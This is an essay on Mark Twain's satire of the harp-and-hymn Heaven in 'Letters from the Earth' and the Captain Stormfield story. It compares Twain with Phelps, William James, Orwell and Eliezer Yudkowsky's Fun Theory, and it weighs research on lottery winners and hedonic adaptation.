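# Mark Twain's Heaven of Harps and Hymns as a Failed Utopia

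## What does "Letters from the Earth" say is wrong with Heaven?

In the popular Christian picture of Heaven, the saved stand before God's throne and sing, play harps and praise him for ever. The American novelist and humorist Mark Twain (1835–1910) thought this Heaven an absurd thing to want, and he attacked it in two late works. "Extract from Captain Stormfield's Visit to Heaven" is a comic story he published between 1907 and 1909. He wrote "Letters from the Earth" in 1909 and did not expect anyone to print it. A century later the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same Heaven as a warning to anyone designing a good future, in his essays on "Fun Theory". Fun Theory is his name for the study of what makes a very long or much improved life worth living.

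A utopia is an imagined perfect society, and "failed utopia" is a later description of the Heaven Twain mocked. Twain's own words in *Letters from the Earth* include "grotesque" and "bedlam".

### Where the harps came from

The imagery comes from Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, in which a man named John describes a vision of God's throne. In the King James version, twenty-four elders in white robes and gold crowns sit around the throne, and four winged beasts "rest not day and night" from calling God holy. The beasts and the elders all have harps. Later John hears harpers and a song that only 144,000 people can learn, and he sees the victors over a monstrous beast standing on a sea of glass with "the harps of God". A multitude from all nations also serves God day and night, but they carry palm branches. The popular picture, in which everyone has a harp and the music never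 stops, departs from John's account, which gives harps only to some and includes half an hour of silence.

Preachers and hymn-writers kept these few images before Americans. Gary Scott Smith, in *Heaven in the American Imagination*, traces a line from Richard Baxter's *Saints' Everlasting Rest* (1649) to the New England Puritans, who typically described the redeemed as constantly worshipping God. Before the Civil War, Calvinist ministers said little about company in Heaven. In one account, a husband would be so absorbed in Jesus that his wife might stand beside him for ages before he thought of looking at her. Baker (2014), in a dissertation on literate white people in the Deep South, found that in 1820 their ideas of the afterlife stayed close to the King James Bible. They argued about who would get into Heaven and how, but rarely about what they would find there.

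The hymns were more specific, and Twain hardly had to exaggerate. One version of *Jerusalem, My Happy Home*, which has roots in the sixteenth century, has King David standing "with harp in hand" as master of the choir. An 1870 printing of *Jerusalem, my happy home!* looks forward to a city "Where congregations ne'er break up, And Sabbaths have no end", which is very close to Twain's complaint about "a Sabbath that has no end". In Advent Hymnals' *Jerusalem*, the singers expect that after ten thousand years they will have "no less days to sing God's praise" than when they began.

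But many Christians had already left behind the Heaven that Twain was attacking. Smith reports that, according to the historians Colleen McDannell and Bernhard Lang, the centre of Heaven shifted during the Victorian period from worshipping God to reuniting with one's family. Elizabeth Stuart Phelps's novel *The Gates Ajar* (1868) did much to spread the newer version, and hostile reviewers complained that nobody could know Heaven would have pianos and gingersnaps. Carol Farley Kessler points out in an encyclopedia entry on the novel that Phelps had herself criticised the Heaven of harps and hymn-books, and that Twain borrowed from her, though he said he had burlesqued her.

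The suspicion that Heaven might be dull did not begin with Twain either. *Library Journal*'s review of *Heaven in the American Imagination* dates the fear of boredom there to the more leisured years after the Civil War. But Michael Wigglesworth's Puritan poem *The Day of Doom* (1662), which Smith quotes, already promises delights that will not grow stale "Through frequency of use". That promise suggests the worry already existed. Twain added an argument, with premises and something like data.

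### A book Twain did not expect to print

Twain wrote the letters in the autumn of 1909, a few months before he died. He pinned a clipping from the *New York Sun* of 29 October to one page of the manuscript. Albert Bigelow Paine recalled in his biography of Twain (1912) that Twain read the letters aloud as he wrote them, "and we laughed ourselves weak". Twain wrote to a friend, Elizabeth Wallace, that the book would never be published because publishing it would be a felony. *Mark Twain's Literary Afterlife* (2009), a blog essay, dates that letter to 13 November. Paine did print an extract from the passage on Heaven, which kept the singing and the harps but left out the sex. The rest was published fifty years later.

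The work as people now read it joins two manuscripts. The shorter one tells how God made the universe and the animals, and it breaks off mid-sentence on its thirteenth page. Paine wrote on that page that the fragment had suggested the letters but that the letters did not continue it. Bernard DeVoto, the critic who took over editing Twain's unpublished papers after Paine's death in 1937, disagreed and ran the two together. The critical text's editors agree with DeVoto. *Mark Twain's Literary Afterlife* points out that the choice matters because only the fragment identifies the letter-writer as Satan. Without it he is an unnamed immortal, which is also how Paine describes him.

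DeVoto had the book ready for the printer in March 1939. Twain's daughter Clara Clemens objected that parts of it distorted her father's ideas, and the trustees of the estate dropped the project. Henry Nash Smith, in his preface to the 1962 *Letters From The Earth*, reports that she had since withdrawn her objections, by which time Twain's standing as a major writer was secure. The blog essay credits the Cold War and Soviet taunts about American censorship, but gives no source for this. DeVoto also renumbered the letters. Twain had given some of them fancifully high numbers, as if others had gone missing, and the one on Heaven, which he headed "Letter IV", became Letter II. Twain never prepared any of it for the press, and it has the loose ends of a lightly revised draft that he read to friends.

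### Satan's case against the Heaven people invented

In the opening fragment, Satan is still an archangel and mostly in good standing. He makes sarcastic remarks about the Creation, ordinary angels report him, and God banishes him for one celestial day, which is a thousand years on earth. He passes the time by visiting the earth to see how "the Human-Race experiment" is getting on, and writes home privately to the archangels Michael and Gabriel.

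Twain's observer, Satan, knows what Heaven is like because he lives there, so he can treat the human version as a curious local belief without arguing about whether Heaven exists. In the fragment, God also tells him that nobody can fairly ask a creature to act "counter to the law of his nature". Satan's later complaint fits this principle, because people have designed for themselves a Heaven that would require them to act against their nature.

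Letter II begins with Satan observing that people have left sex out of their Heaven. He compares them to a man dying in a desert who may have everything he longs for except one thing, and chooses to do without water. Satan then lists what people enjoy and what they do not, invites Michael and Gabriel to guess what sort of Heaven such creatures would invent, and describes it.

| On earth, according to Satan | In the Heaven people have invented |
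|---|---|
| People prize sex above all other pleasures combined | There is none, and prayer takes its place |
| Most men cannot sing, and most will not stay beyond two hours where others are singing | Everybody sings, twelve hours a day, and everybody stays |
| Two men in a hundred can play an instrument, and fewer than four want to learn | Everybody plays a harp, all at the same time |
| Forty-nine men in fifty find the Sabbath a bore | Church lasts for ever |
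| Everyone likes variety, and all sane people detest noise | There is one hymn of about a dozen words, and millions of voices scream it |
| All nations dislike one another | All nations mix as equals and brothers |
| Everyone uses his intellect constantly and enjoys perfecting some skill | There is nothing for the intellect to do |

Satan concludes that the place contains everything a man finds repulsive "and not a single thing he likes".

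The rows contain different kinds of criticism. The one about nations is a charge of hypocrisy. White Americans who kept Black people out of their schools and churches said they longed for a Heaven where all would embrace, and Satan finds this very funny. The charge hardly counts against Heaven, which on this point is better than the people who want to go there. It also shows that a place can frustrate people's actual preferences without being any worse, which is a problem for the other criticisms in the list.

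The absence of sex in Twain's Heaven has some basis in scripture, since the 144,000 who can learn the new song in Revelation are virgins, "not defiled with women".

The row about skill is the strongest. Twain writes that a street urchin who beats his friends at games practises as keenly as any sculptor or mathematician, and that none of them could be happy "if his talent were put under an interdict". Heaven gives them nothing to practise. Satan mentions that a man who could not sing on earth can sing once he arrives, so he misses even the pleasure of learning how. This criticism fits the hymns but is less fair to the Puritans, who, according to Smith, expected Heaven to be a marvellous opportunity for learning, where the riddles of this life would become clear.

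Satan also says that all this is for God, who looks out over his miles of worshippers "and smiles, and purrs". In a line that Twain cut, God conducts the music with his sceptre. Satan guesses that the inventor of this Heaven copied the scene from the court ceremonies of some petty kingdom. If he is right, that would help explain why Heaven doesn't suit the people in it, since a court ceremony is designed to please the king rather than the courtiers.

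### The figures and the premises

Twain invents his numbers for comic effect and uses them carelessly. He says that two men in a hundred can play an instrument, and a page later he gives the same proportion as "twenty in the thousand", as if it were a new fact. He says that everyone exercises his intellect ceaselessly, while also claiming that "not two human beings in ten thousand have anything to think with".

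Satan says that people on earth can stand an hour and a quarter of church once a week. Twelve hours of singing a day in Heaven comes to 84 hours a week, so Twain's figures imply about 67 times as much worship as people can stand. The multitude in Revelation serves God "day and night", which taken literally means 168 hours a week, or about 134 times as much as they can stand.

The argument would be almost as strong if these figures were wrong, for example if ten men in a hundred played an instrument or congregations could happily sit for three hours. It depends on four premises: most people get little pleasure from long stretches of singing, harp-playing and worship; they tire of repetition and need something to get better at; Heaven consists only of these activities; and people keep their earthly tastes after they die.

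Twain offers no evidence that people enjoy worship as little as Satan says, beyond what he had noticed in church. The third premise is false as stated, because heaven also offers things people like. Revelation promises the multitude that they will no longer hunger or thirst and that God will wipe away their tears, and the singer of the 1870 hymn expects to see friends. Satan's argument is stronger if it is limited to how the saved spend their time, because the end of hunger and grief, though welcome, does not give them anything to do.

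The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which Twain never defends. His Satan grants that Heaven changes what people can do, since the tone-deaf can suddenly sing. A believer can reply that it also changes what they enjoy. That change would have to be so large that someone who now has had enough after 75 minutes a week would be glad of 84 hours. A person might reasonably hope for that, but the people Satan hears hope to be happy there as they are.

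### Nobody practises the harp

Satan's second argument, which doesn't depend on whether Heaven is pleasant, is that devout old men do nothing practical to prepare for it. He reports that they spend much of their time dreaming of the day they will enter Heaven, but "you never see one of them with a harp", and nobody hears them singing either. People who truly expected to move to a country where everyone plays the harp would presumably learn to play it. Twain infers from the men's lack of preparation that Heaven is unreal to them.

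This argument is weak as it stands. Churchgoers did sing every Sunday. Twain was fond of at least one hymn, Reginald Heber's "From Greenland's icy mountains", which his editors list among his favourites and which he parodies later in the same work. If people gain musical ability when they arrive in Heaven, they don't need to practise. No minister told believers that admission depended on playing the harp, and they did prepare in the ways they thought Heaven required, by praying, repenting and trying to keep the commandments.

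The argument is stronger when applied to church than to the harp. People could have worshipped more, on any day of the week, but by Satan's account they would sit through no more than an hour and a quarter on Sunday and were grateful when the preacher raised his hands for the benediction. They mostly chose not to worship longer, yet still longed for an eternity of it.

Satan says of these people that "they think they think they are going to enjoy it", but he does not call them liars. Someone who thinks he will enjoy Heaven has pictured himself there and formed an expectation, perhaps a mistaken one. The people in Letter II have not pictured it. They have accepted Heaven "without thinking, without reflection, without examination", and they mistake the warm feeling the word gives them for a judgment about what living there would be like. Satan blames stupidity, but his argument doesn't depend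 on it. Clever people can also go a lifetime without comparing the church service they know with the endless one they hope for, if nothing forces them to. Captain Stormfield, in the story Twain did publish, has to make the comparison when he arrives in Heaven and somebody hands him a harp.

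## What does Captain Stormfield find when he gets there?

In Twain's *Extract from Captain Stormfield's Visit to Heaven* (1909), Eli Stormfield, a San Francisco sea captain, has been dead for about thirty years when he reaches Heaven. He arrives at the wrong gate and admits, blushing, that he left his course to race a comet. The clerks there mostly handle people from other planets and have never heard of California or America. One of them takes a day or two to find the earth on a map, where it is called "the Wart". They let Stormfield in, but he hangs about the office waiting for his harp, wreath, halo, hymn-book and palm branch. The head clerk, who has studied the customs of his own part of Heaven for thirty-seven million years, has no idea what Stormfield is talking about.

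Stormfield wanders off, finds nobody who speaks his language, and comes back the next day having concluded that "a man's got to be in his own Heaven to be happy". The clerk is surprised that he thought one Heaven would suit everybody and sends him home by wishing-carpet.

### One day in the choir

In Stormfield's own district the clerks have a harp, a hymn-book, a pair of wings and a size 13 halo ready for him. When he sees himself in the mirror, he is so happy he could jump over a house. Then he sets out for the cloud banks with about a million other new arrivals. On the way they meet a crowd coming back, all looking "meek and uncomfortable". A young man asks Stormfield to hold his halo for a minute and disappears. A woman does the same with her palm branch, and a girl with her harp.

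On his cloud Stormfield feels he is in Heaven at last, and he strikes up the only tune he knows while the people around him play different ones. After sixteen or seventeen hours of this, on and off, he and the old gentleman next to him are both sighing. The old man asks whether Stormfield could learn another tune, but he has tried and can't. They agree to call it half a day, and Stormfield gets rid of his things by asking a newcomer to hold them.

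Sam Bartlett, a friend who died long before Stormfield, explains that new arrivals ask for harps because they have taken the Bible's figurative language literally, and Heaven grants any "harmless and reasonable" request. They sing and play for about a day and never go back to the choir. The cloud bank is where the noise can't bother the older residents.

In "Letters from the Earth", Satan argues from how people behave in church to how they would feel in Heaven, and the believers never have to find out whether he is right. Stormfield gets what he wished for and changes his mind without anyone arguing with him. The story is kinder to believers than Satan is, since they lose only a day to their mistake. It is also a better way to settle the question, because Stormfield doesn't have to accept anybody's theory of what he enjoys. But this works out well only because he is free to leave, since if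 he had to stay in the choir he would learn the same lesson and be stuck there.

Twain decides how the trial comes out, so it can't show what real people would do. He lets Stormfield keep his earthly tastes, an assumption that Satan's argument depends on but that Satan never defends. He also withholds the musical gift that everyone receives in the Heaven Satan describes. Stormfield knows one tune and can't learn a second, which makes it easy for Twain to show him getting bored. A church organist might have lasted much longer. Still, Stormfield stays about thirteen times as long as the hour and a quarter that Satan's churchgoers can stand.

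Twain keeps hymns in the better Heaven too. Stormfield later sends for his halo and harp to attend a reception for a converted barkeeper from Jersey City. He calls the choir's singing there "noble music", at least until the uneducated join in, and he enjoys the evening.

### Forty years of drafts

Twain modeled Stormfield on Edgar "Ned" Wakeman, a steamship captain who worked out of San Francisco and, according to Twain, knew the Bible by heart. In the Mark Twain Project's *Autobiographical Dictation, 29 August 1906*, Twain recalls making two voyages with Wakeman, hearing him describe a visit to Heaven, and writing it down early in 1868. The editors say that Twain sailed with Wakeman only once, in 1866, and heard about the visit, which was a dream, in Panama City in late July 1868. They consider early 1869 a plausible date for the first draft. That date also fits Twain's statement that he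 had turned the tale into a burlesque of Elizabeth Stuart Phelps's novel *The Gates Ajar*, published in November 1868.

In a March 1878 letter to his brother, which the Mark Twain Project published as *To Orion Clemens* (2007), Twain said he had mapped out the story nine years earlier and had written it twice without success. His friend the novelist William Dean Howells wanted him to publish it first in England, with an endorsement from Dean Stanley of Westminster to "draw some of the teeth of the religious press". Twain wrote most of the story between 1878 and 1881 but then held it back because he feared it would hurt his reputation.

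Twain offered the story to George Harvey for *Harper's Monthly* in 1906. Harvey thought it too controversial for religious readers but printed it a year later. *January 1908*, a page in the online chronicle Twain's Geography, dates the two instalments to December 1907 and January 1908, and the book to October 1909. It was the last book Twain published, and it appeared in the same autumn that he wrote Satan's letters, his harshest attack on the traditional Heaven. He had imagined the story's better Heaven nearly thirty years earlier.

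### Work, pain and a choice of age

Sam tells Stormfield that Heaven is "the busiest place you ever heard of", and that a man as active as Stormfield would go mad in six months with nothing to do. People choose their own occupation, and all the powers of Heaven help them succeed if they do their best. A shoemaker with the soul of a poet no longer has to make shoes. But people must earn a thing before they can enjoy it, as on earth. Stormfield, for example, will enjoy his dinner because he is tired and hungry. This answers Satan's complaint that Heaven gives people no skill to practise.

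Stormfield assumes that there will at least be no more pain. Sam tells him that there is plenty of pain and suffering, but the pain doesn't kill and the suffering doesn't last. Sam thinks this is good because nothing is happiness in itself. Happiness, he says, is "only a *contrast* with something that ain't pleasant", so it ends when the novelty goes and the contrast fades, and a person then needs something fresh. By his reasoning, heaven's steady supply of pain keeps providing new contrasts, so the happiness never runs out.

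The theory fits much of what happens to Stormfield. He is overjoyed to arrive after thirty lonely years in space, and "most outrageously happy" when he gets away from the choir. But Sam confuses two ideas, that pleasure needs novelty and that it needs pain, and only the second is a reason to have suffering in Heaven. Twain also gives a counterexample, Sandy McWilliams, an angel from New Jersey who has a cranberry farm. After twenty-seven years in Heaven, Sandy says that he enjoys learning "all the time" and doesn't mention needing to suffer in between.

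Sandy died at seventy-two and is still seventy-two, though anyone in Heaven can become young by wishing it. He says everyone tries. He spent two weeks with curly hair and butterfly wings, going to dances and picnics, and found it "an awful bore". The young people's talk was too simple for him, and the old people took him for a conceited upstart. A man who arrives at ninety tries being fourteen for a couple of hours, feels foolish, and works his way back up to ninety. Bright young people let their bodies age as their minds do.

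As with the choir, people get their wish and then give it up. This removes the sameness of a Heaven in which everyone is thirty for ever. But Sandy's explanation, that people are most comfortable with what they are used to, is in tension with Sam's claim that they always need something fresh. Twain doesn't try to reconcile the two, but perhaps both are right, and people want new things to do while remaining recognisably themselves.

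### Wishes that involve other people

Stormfield sees a difficulty in all this freedom and is starting to ask about a young mother who has lost her child when a grey-haired woman walks past in tears. Sandy recognises her. He hasn't spoken to her, but he has seen similar cases and guesses that she has found her daughter, who died at the age of two. For twenty-seven years the woman consoled herself by repeating that they would meet in Heaven, "never more to part". But the daughter chose to grow up. She has spent the time learning science and cares for nothing else, while her mother knows only how to grow and sell cranberries. Sandy expects the two to adjust "by and by", but not this year or next.

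The episode is the most serious in the story, and Sam's rules don't resolve it. Stormfield can take up the harp and put it down without affecting anyone else, but the mother's wish requires her daughter to have stayed a baby for twenty-seven years, which would have been terrible for the daughter. No Heaven could satisfy them both without changing what one of them wants. Twain sides with the daughter but acknowledges the mother's loss.

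Twain treats the same problem as comedy with the patriarchs. The Brooklyn preacher Talmage tells his congregation that he will embrace Abraham, Isaac and Jacob and weep on them. Sixty thousand people arrive every day with the same plan, and Sandy reckons that the old men would have to be hugged for "thirty-two hours in the twenty-four". The patriarchs decline, and hardly anybody sees them. When Moses and Esau appear at the barkeeper's reception, they say one sentence and vanish. Sandy tells Stormfield that he might go to receptions for forty thousand years without seeing such a pair again.

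Sandy explains that heaven is an absolute monarchy with viceroys, princes and a hundred orders of nobility. Kings lose their earthly rank when they arrive, and Charles II is now a comedian. Heaven gives high rank to people the world overlooked. Shakespeare walks behind Edward Billings, a Tennessee tailor whose poems nobody would print. One night, when Billings was ill and half starved, his neighbours crowned him with cabbage leaves and rode him about the village on a rail. He died before morning. The greatest soldier is Absalom Jones, a bricklayer whom the army rejected because he had lost both thumbs and some front teeth. A Hoboken sausage-maker who secretly fed the hungry is now a baronet. Muhammad, Buddha and Confucius rank among the prophets, well ahead of Shakespeare.

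These ranks correct an injustice, but they leave nearly everyone at the bottom. Sandy calls himself a "mudsill", and no commoner could attend Billings's reception. Sandy defends the ranks by saying that Stormfield would bore the patriarchs and they would talk over his head. That may be a good reason for them not to dine together, but it is a poor reason for a government in which nobody has a vote. Twain has Sandy compare this government to Russia.

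Sandy is lonely, too. He praises Heaven because anybody can find the sort of people he prefers, but later complains that a man there mostly misses company "of his own sort and color and language". White Americans are so few among the Native Americans who lived and died before them that visiting scholars take them for diseased specimens. Twain is mocking white self-importance, but Sandy talks about his neighbours with contempt and Stormfield doesn't object. Satan laughed at white Christians who longed for a Heaven where all nations would embrace, and in Stormfield's Heaven the nations hardly ever mix after singing in the choir on the first day.

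### Is the harp-and-hymn Heaven a caricature?

"Stormfield" mocks a misreading of the Bible. Sam says that new arrivals have made this mistake, and the real Heaven turns out to be "as blissful and lovely as it can be". A Christian might object that Revelation is a book of symbols and that no sensible believer expects to spend eternity on a cloud, but Twain has already granted the point about symbols through Sam.

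Readers of LessWrong, an online forum, had the same argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). Jon_R, an agnostic who had spent two years at a Bible college, objected that Revelation's closing description of Heaven is symbolic and includes no endless hymn-singing. Another reader, Timwi, replied that many people must imagine Heaven that way, or "we wouldn't all have heard that idea". Timwi's reasoning shows only that the picture is well known. A third commenter thought that most believers would disown it.

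Surveys support the third commenter more than Timwi. In a Pew Research Center poll of 6,485 American adults, reported by Christianity Today (2021), 73 per cent believed in Heaven. Sixty-nine per cent thought people there are definitely or probably free from suffering, 65 per cent that they rejoin loved ones, 62 per cent that they can meet God, and 60 per cent that they have perfectly healthy bodies. Pew gives the figure for reunion as a share of all adults, so about nine in ten of those who believe in Heaven expect it. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) found in *Religious and spiritual beliefs* that most Americans still believe in Heaven. None of those four expectations involves a harp, but they also don't cover how people will spend their time, which was Twain's question.

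Some believers give up the harps but keep the endless worship. Lauren King, a retired English professor, admits in Christianity Today's *Life in Heaven* that many people suspect Heaven is dull. King calls the harps tools, "maybe real, maybe symbolic", and says the reality behind them is glorifying and enjoying God for ever. To show why this wouldn't be boring, King imagines a couple in love, or a crowd whose team has just won a championship, frozen in that moment with no sense of time passing. Twain's satire still partly applies to King's Heaven, which offers one activity and nothing to achieve. But Stormfield grows tired because the hours go by, which doesn't happen in King's Heaven.

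### Phelps and James

Phelps was a believer, and in *The Gates Ajar* she rejected the harp-and-hymn Heaven nearly forty years before Twain published Stormfield's story. Her heroine, Aunt Winifred, meets Deacon Quirk in his potato field and asks whether he would be happy, if he went to Heaven exactly as he is, to stand in a choir in a white dress for ever. The deacon admits that he might wonder how his son would get the potatoes hoed without him, but then says he expects God to transform his mind so that he can appreciate the place. His answer is also the best reply to Satan's argument in the letters, which Twain wrote forty years after Phelps's book.

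Twain dismissed her version as "a mean little ten-cent heaven about the size of Rhode Island". In his own, the clerk looks for the earth on a map the size of Rhode Island. Apart from scale, the two heavens have a good deal in common. Kessler's encyclopedia entry on *The Gates Ajar* quotes Winifred asking, "Can't people tell picture from substance, a metaphor from its meaning?" Sam Bartlett explains the harps in the same way. Winifred also promises work suited to each person's talents, and expects great thinkers to stand aside for labourers and paupers. Kessler credits the scholars Howard Baetzhold and Joseph McCullough with pointing out Twain's borrowing.

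Twain differs from Phelps on reunion. Her Winifred thinks that a small child would begin Heaven as a small child, with ginger-snaps if she wants them, and recites a poem about a place "Where the mother finds the child". Twain's mother has probably found her child too, but she is weeping. Phelps was writing for people who had lost sons and brothers in the Civil War, so she had good reason not to suggest that a reunion might bring grief.

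William James, the Harvard philosopher and psychologist, extended the complaint beyond religion in "The Dilemma of Determinism", an address to divinity students that he published in 1884. He asks why any picture of paradise or utopia makes people yawn and want to escape. He finds the "white-robed harp-playing heaven of our sabbath-schools" no worse in this respect than the "ladylike tea-table elysium" that the English philosopher Herbert Spencer expected progress to bring about on earth. James's explanation, which is close to Sam's, is that a good thing must be "menaced, be occasionally lost" before anyone can fully feel its goodness. James could not have read the story, which Twain had not yet published.

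James, however, offers this as the best case for a view he goes on to reject. On that view, good and evil matter only as material for experience, and he thinks people who really believed it would stop caring whether evil happened. Sam's theory has the same weakness. If happiness is only contrast, anyone who cures a neighbour's pain also takes away some of the neighbour's future happiness, and if Heaven ran short of suffering, someone would have to add more. Twain avoids the worst of this by making the pain brief and harmless. James would rather we care more about the work and what it achieves than about the feelings it produces, and this suits Stormfield's Heaven better than Sam's theory does. The shoemaker with a poet's soul, for example, presumably wants to write good poems, and would still want to if he had never made a shoe.

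## How does Yudkowsky use the hymn-singing Heaven?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces a strand of that debate, one that mistrusts both nature and bare intelligence, to Yudkowsky's writings. Yudkowsky posted his Fun Theory essays on the blog Overcoming Bias between December 2008 and January 2009 and later moved them to LessWrong. In them he asks what people would do with themselves if the future went well, and he uses the Christian Heaven as an example of a wrong answer.

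Yudkowsky's complaints closely resemble Twain's, but nothing in *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the essays, suggests that he borrowed them. The summary quotes George Orwell and doesn't mention Twain. Yudkowsky quotes Orwell again in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), where he complains that authors make their utopias comforting and safe. People had been joking about harps for well over a century by then, so he could have picked up the idea almost anywhere.

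### Orwell on Heaven

Orwell wrote "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun" for the Christmas 1943 issue of *Tribune*, a British left-wing weekly. He was a socialist, and it bothered him that socialists couldn't describe a future anyone wanted to live in. He thinks Christians have done no better, since their writers either call Heaven indescribable or offer gold, precious stones and endless hymns. Orwell grants that this vision has inspired some fine verse, and quotes *Jerusalem, My Happy Home*, the hymn in which King David leads the choir, but he thinks it has never made an ordinary person want to go there. He says preachers can describe Hell in frightening detail but fall back on words like "bliss" for Heaven.

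Orwell gives an explanation close to Sam Bartlett's, that people can picture happiness only as a contrast. He thinks the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens is convincing because the family seldom eats so well. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. Orwell concludes that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and stop promising happiness. Yudkowsky accepts the observation about utopias but not this conclusion, and tries to work out what a happy world would contain.

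### The good news and the second month

In the first of the 31 Laws, Yudkowsky tells authors to imagine a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while. He thinks people usually imagine the moment they hear about it instead. A tired, hungry peasant is delighted to learn that he will never have to work again and that the streets are gold. Two months later, Yudkowsky says, "it might not be so much fun". The peasant is right that rest would be wonderful today, but he wrongly assumes that it will feel just as good on every later day, when he is no longer tired.

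Twain makes the same point through Stormfield, who has never been happier than when he sees himself in the mirror with his wings and halo, but has left the choir by the next day. Sam's remark that an active man with nothing to do would go mad in six months is even closer to that point, since it concerns idleness rather than music. *What is the desirable end?*, an undated blog post, applies Yudkowsky's test to the Heaven of harps. It asks readers to picture an average afternoon there and consider what would keep them among the choirs once the novelty wore off.

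People make the peasant's mistake outside religion too. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host says that people a few hundred years ago would have described utopia mostly as plenty of food and good shelter. His guest, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, because they are a burden but also hold a life in shape. He asks what would hold it in shape if nobody had to do anything.

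### Do lottery winners get used to it?

Yudkowsky's first Law draws on research into hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return towards its earlier level after good or bad events. In "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" (December 2008), the essay behind the first two Laws, he says that lottery winners end up less happy than they expected, and people who become paralysed end up less miserable.

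The best-known evidence is "Lottery Winners and Accident Victims" (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They questioned 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people who lived in the same areas, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the neighbours at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The gap between winners and neighbours was small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than their neighbours in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

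The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the neighbours, though people often retell it as proof that neither a fortune nor a serious injury makes any lasting difference. The study was also too small to rule out a real benefit from winning. With 22 people in each group, it would more often than not have missed any gain below about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and a gain of that size would be substantial. The researchers did not measure anyone's happiness before the win.

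Later researchers had better data. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald (2007) used a yearly survey of the same British households and found 137 people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000. Two years after winning, their mental well-being had improved by an average of 1.4 points on a 36-point scale. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between five and twenty-two years after a draw, and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had the same chance of winning. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the gain showed no sign of fading. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add nearly 0.4. The prizes had a smaller effect on how happy people said they were.

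So the benefit of good news can last for a decade or more, and Yudkowsky's summary of the research was too gloomy. This does only limited damage to his argument about Heaven, because lottery winners receive money they can spend as they like, whereas the peasant gets permanent rest. In a 2017 study, Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by only about one per cent of the prize, so a person who won a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 kronor a year less. Most of the prizes were too small to retire on, but the winners evidently wanted other things more than time off.

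### What people think they should enjoy

Yudkowsky uses hymns to illustrate his second Law, which warns against filling a utopia with things people ought to enjoy but don't. He says that singing hymns forever doesn't sound like fun, but "you're supposed to enjoy praying, so no one can point this out". Unlike the peasant, who would at least enjoy his first week of rest, a reluctant worshipper may be bored from the first hymn, so this mistake doesn't depend on people getting used to a pleasure.

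Satan's churchgoers in "Letters from the Earth" clearly resemble Yudkowsky's believers, since they can barely sit through the Sunday service yet long for one that never ends. But Twain and Yudkowsky explain the mistake differently. Twain's Satan thinks the believers have never considered the matter, and reports in his first letter that man believes he is going to Heaven because he has "salaried teachers who tell him that". Yudkowsky's believers may well have noticed that they are bored, but keep quiet because saying so would sound impious.

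The returning crowd in "Stormfield" fits Yudkowsky's explanation better than anything in the letters does. These people have just found out that the choir is dull, but they walk past a million newcomers who are about to join it without warning them. Stormfield doesn't warn anyone either when his turn comes.

A drawback of Yudkowsky's explanation is that it lets him dismiss any believer who disagrees. If a woman says she loves to worship, he can answer that she is supposed to say so. Evidence that doesn't rely on her word would help. In "Prolegomena", Yudkowsky recalls finding prayer very boring as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family, and he suspects that a brain scan of believers praising God would show little activity in their pleasure centres.

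Researchers have since run something like this scan, and the result goes against him. AuntMinnie's *fMRI finds where God might dwell in the brain* describes a study in which devoutly religious people reported spiritual feelings while in a scanner. These feelings coincided with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps process reward. The participants described peace and warmth, and many were in tears by the end. So some people really do enjoy worship. But a session that moves people to tears isn't a typical hour of church, and the scans can't show how the same people would feel after a year of it. Satan's method of watching how long people choose to stay is cruder, but it tests more directly whether the enjoyment lasts.

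### Stormfield's Heaven and the Laws

Twain and Yudkowsky also agree on much of what should replace the hymn-singing. The third Law recommends "clearing out low-quality drudgery to make way for high-quality challenge", and Twain's shoemaker, who no longer makes shoes and can try to become a poet, is almost an example of this. Both writers think the peasant needs a better job, and they want people to work at something difficult.

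Under the fourth Law, people should have novelty, preferably of a kind that teaches them something. Sandy McWilliams says he is always learning, but he has also spent twenty-seven years on a cranberry farm, which suggests that not every pleasure needs to be new. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that a person might run out of interesting things to find in Shakespeare after a few decades without losing his enjoyment of a cup of tea. Perhaps Sandy's studies give him novelty, while his enjoyment of farming doesn't depend on it.

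Yudkowsky and Sam disagree about steady improvement. Yudkowsky's eighth Law says that each person's life should get better and better, faster than they can get used to the improvement. Sam's theory of contrast doesn't require this, since a person could go from pain to relief to boredom and back again for ever without ending up any better off. Yudkowsky recognises that if each improvement took exponentially more resources, a whole galaxy would keep one mind happy for only some thousands of years.

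Suppose, for illustration, that a mind begins with one kilogram of matter and needs twice as much every century. The Milky Way has a mass of roughly 10⁴² kilograms, or about 2¹⁴⁰, so the mind would use it up after 140 doublings, which is 14,000 years. Twain's head clerk has spent far longer than that, thirty-seven million years, studying one part of Heaven. Yudkowsky hopes that happiness can grow without using so much matter, but the eighth Law is much harder to keep forever than anything Sam asks for.

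Twain and Yudkowsky recommend nearly the same thing about pain, but for different reasons. In his twenty-fourth Law, Yudkowsky considers a world in which mistakes still hurt but in proportion, so that a careless person might get a blister but wouldn't spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Pain in Stormfield's Heaven also exists but does no lasting harm. Sam thinks happiness would be impossible without it. Yudkowsky doubts this because pleasure and pain depend on different brain systems, and he leaves open the possibility of abolishing pain altogether. He says fiction can't abolish it, though, because stories need something to go wrong.

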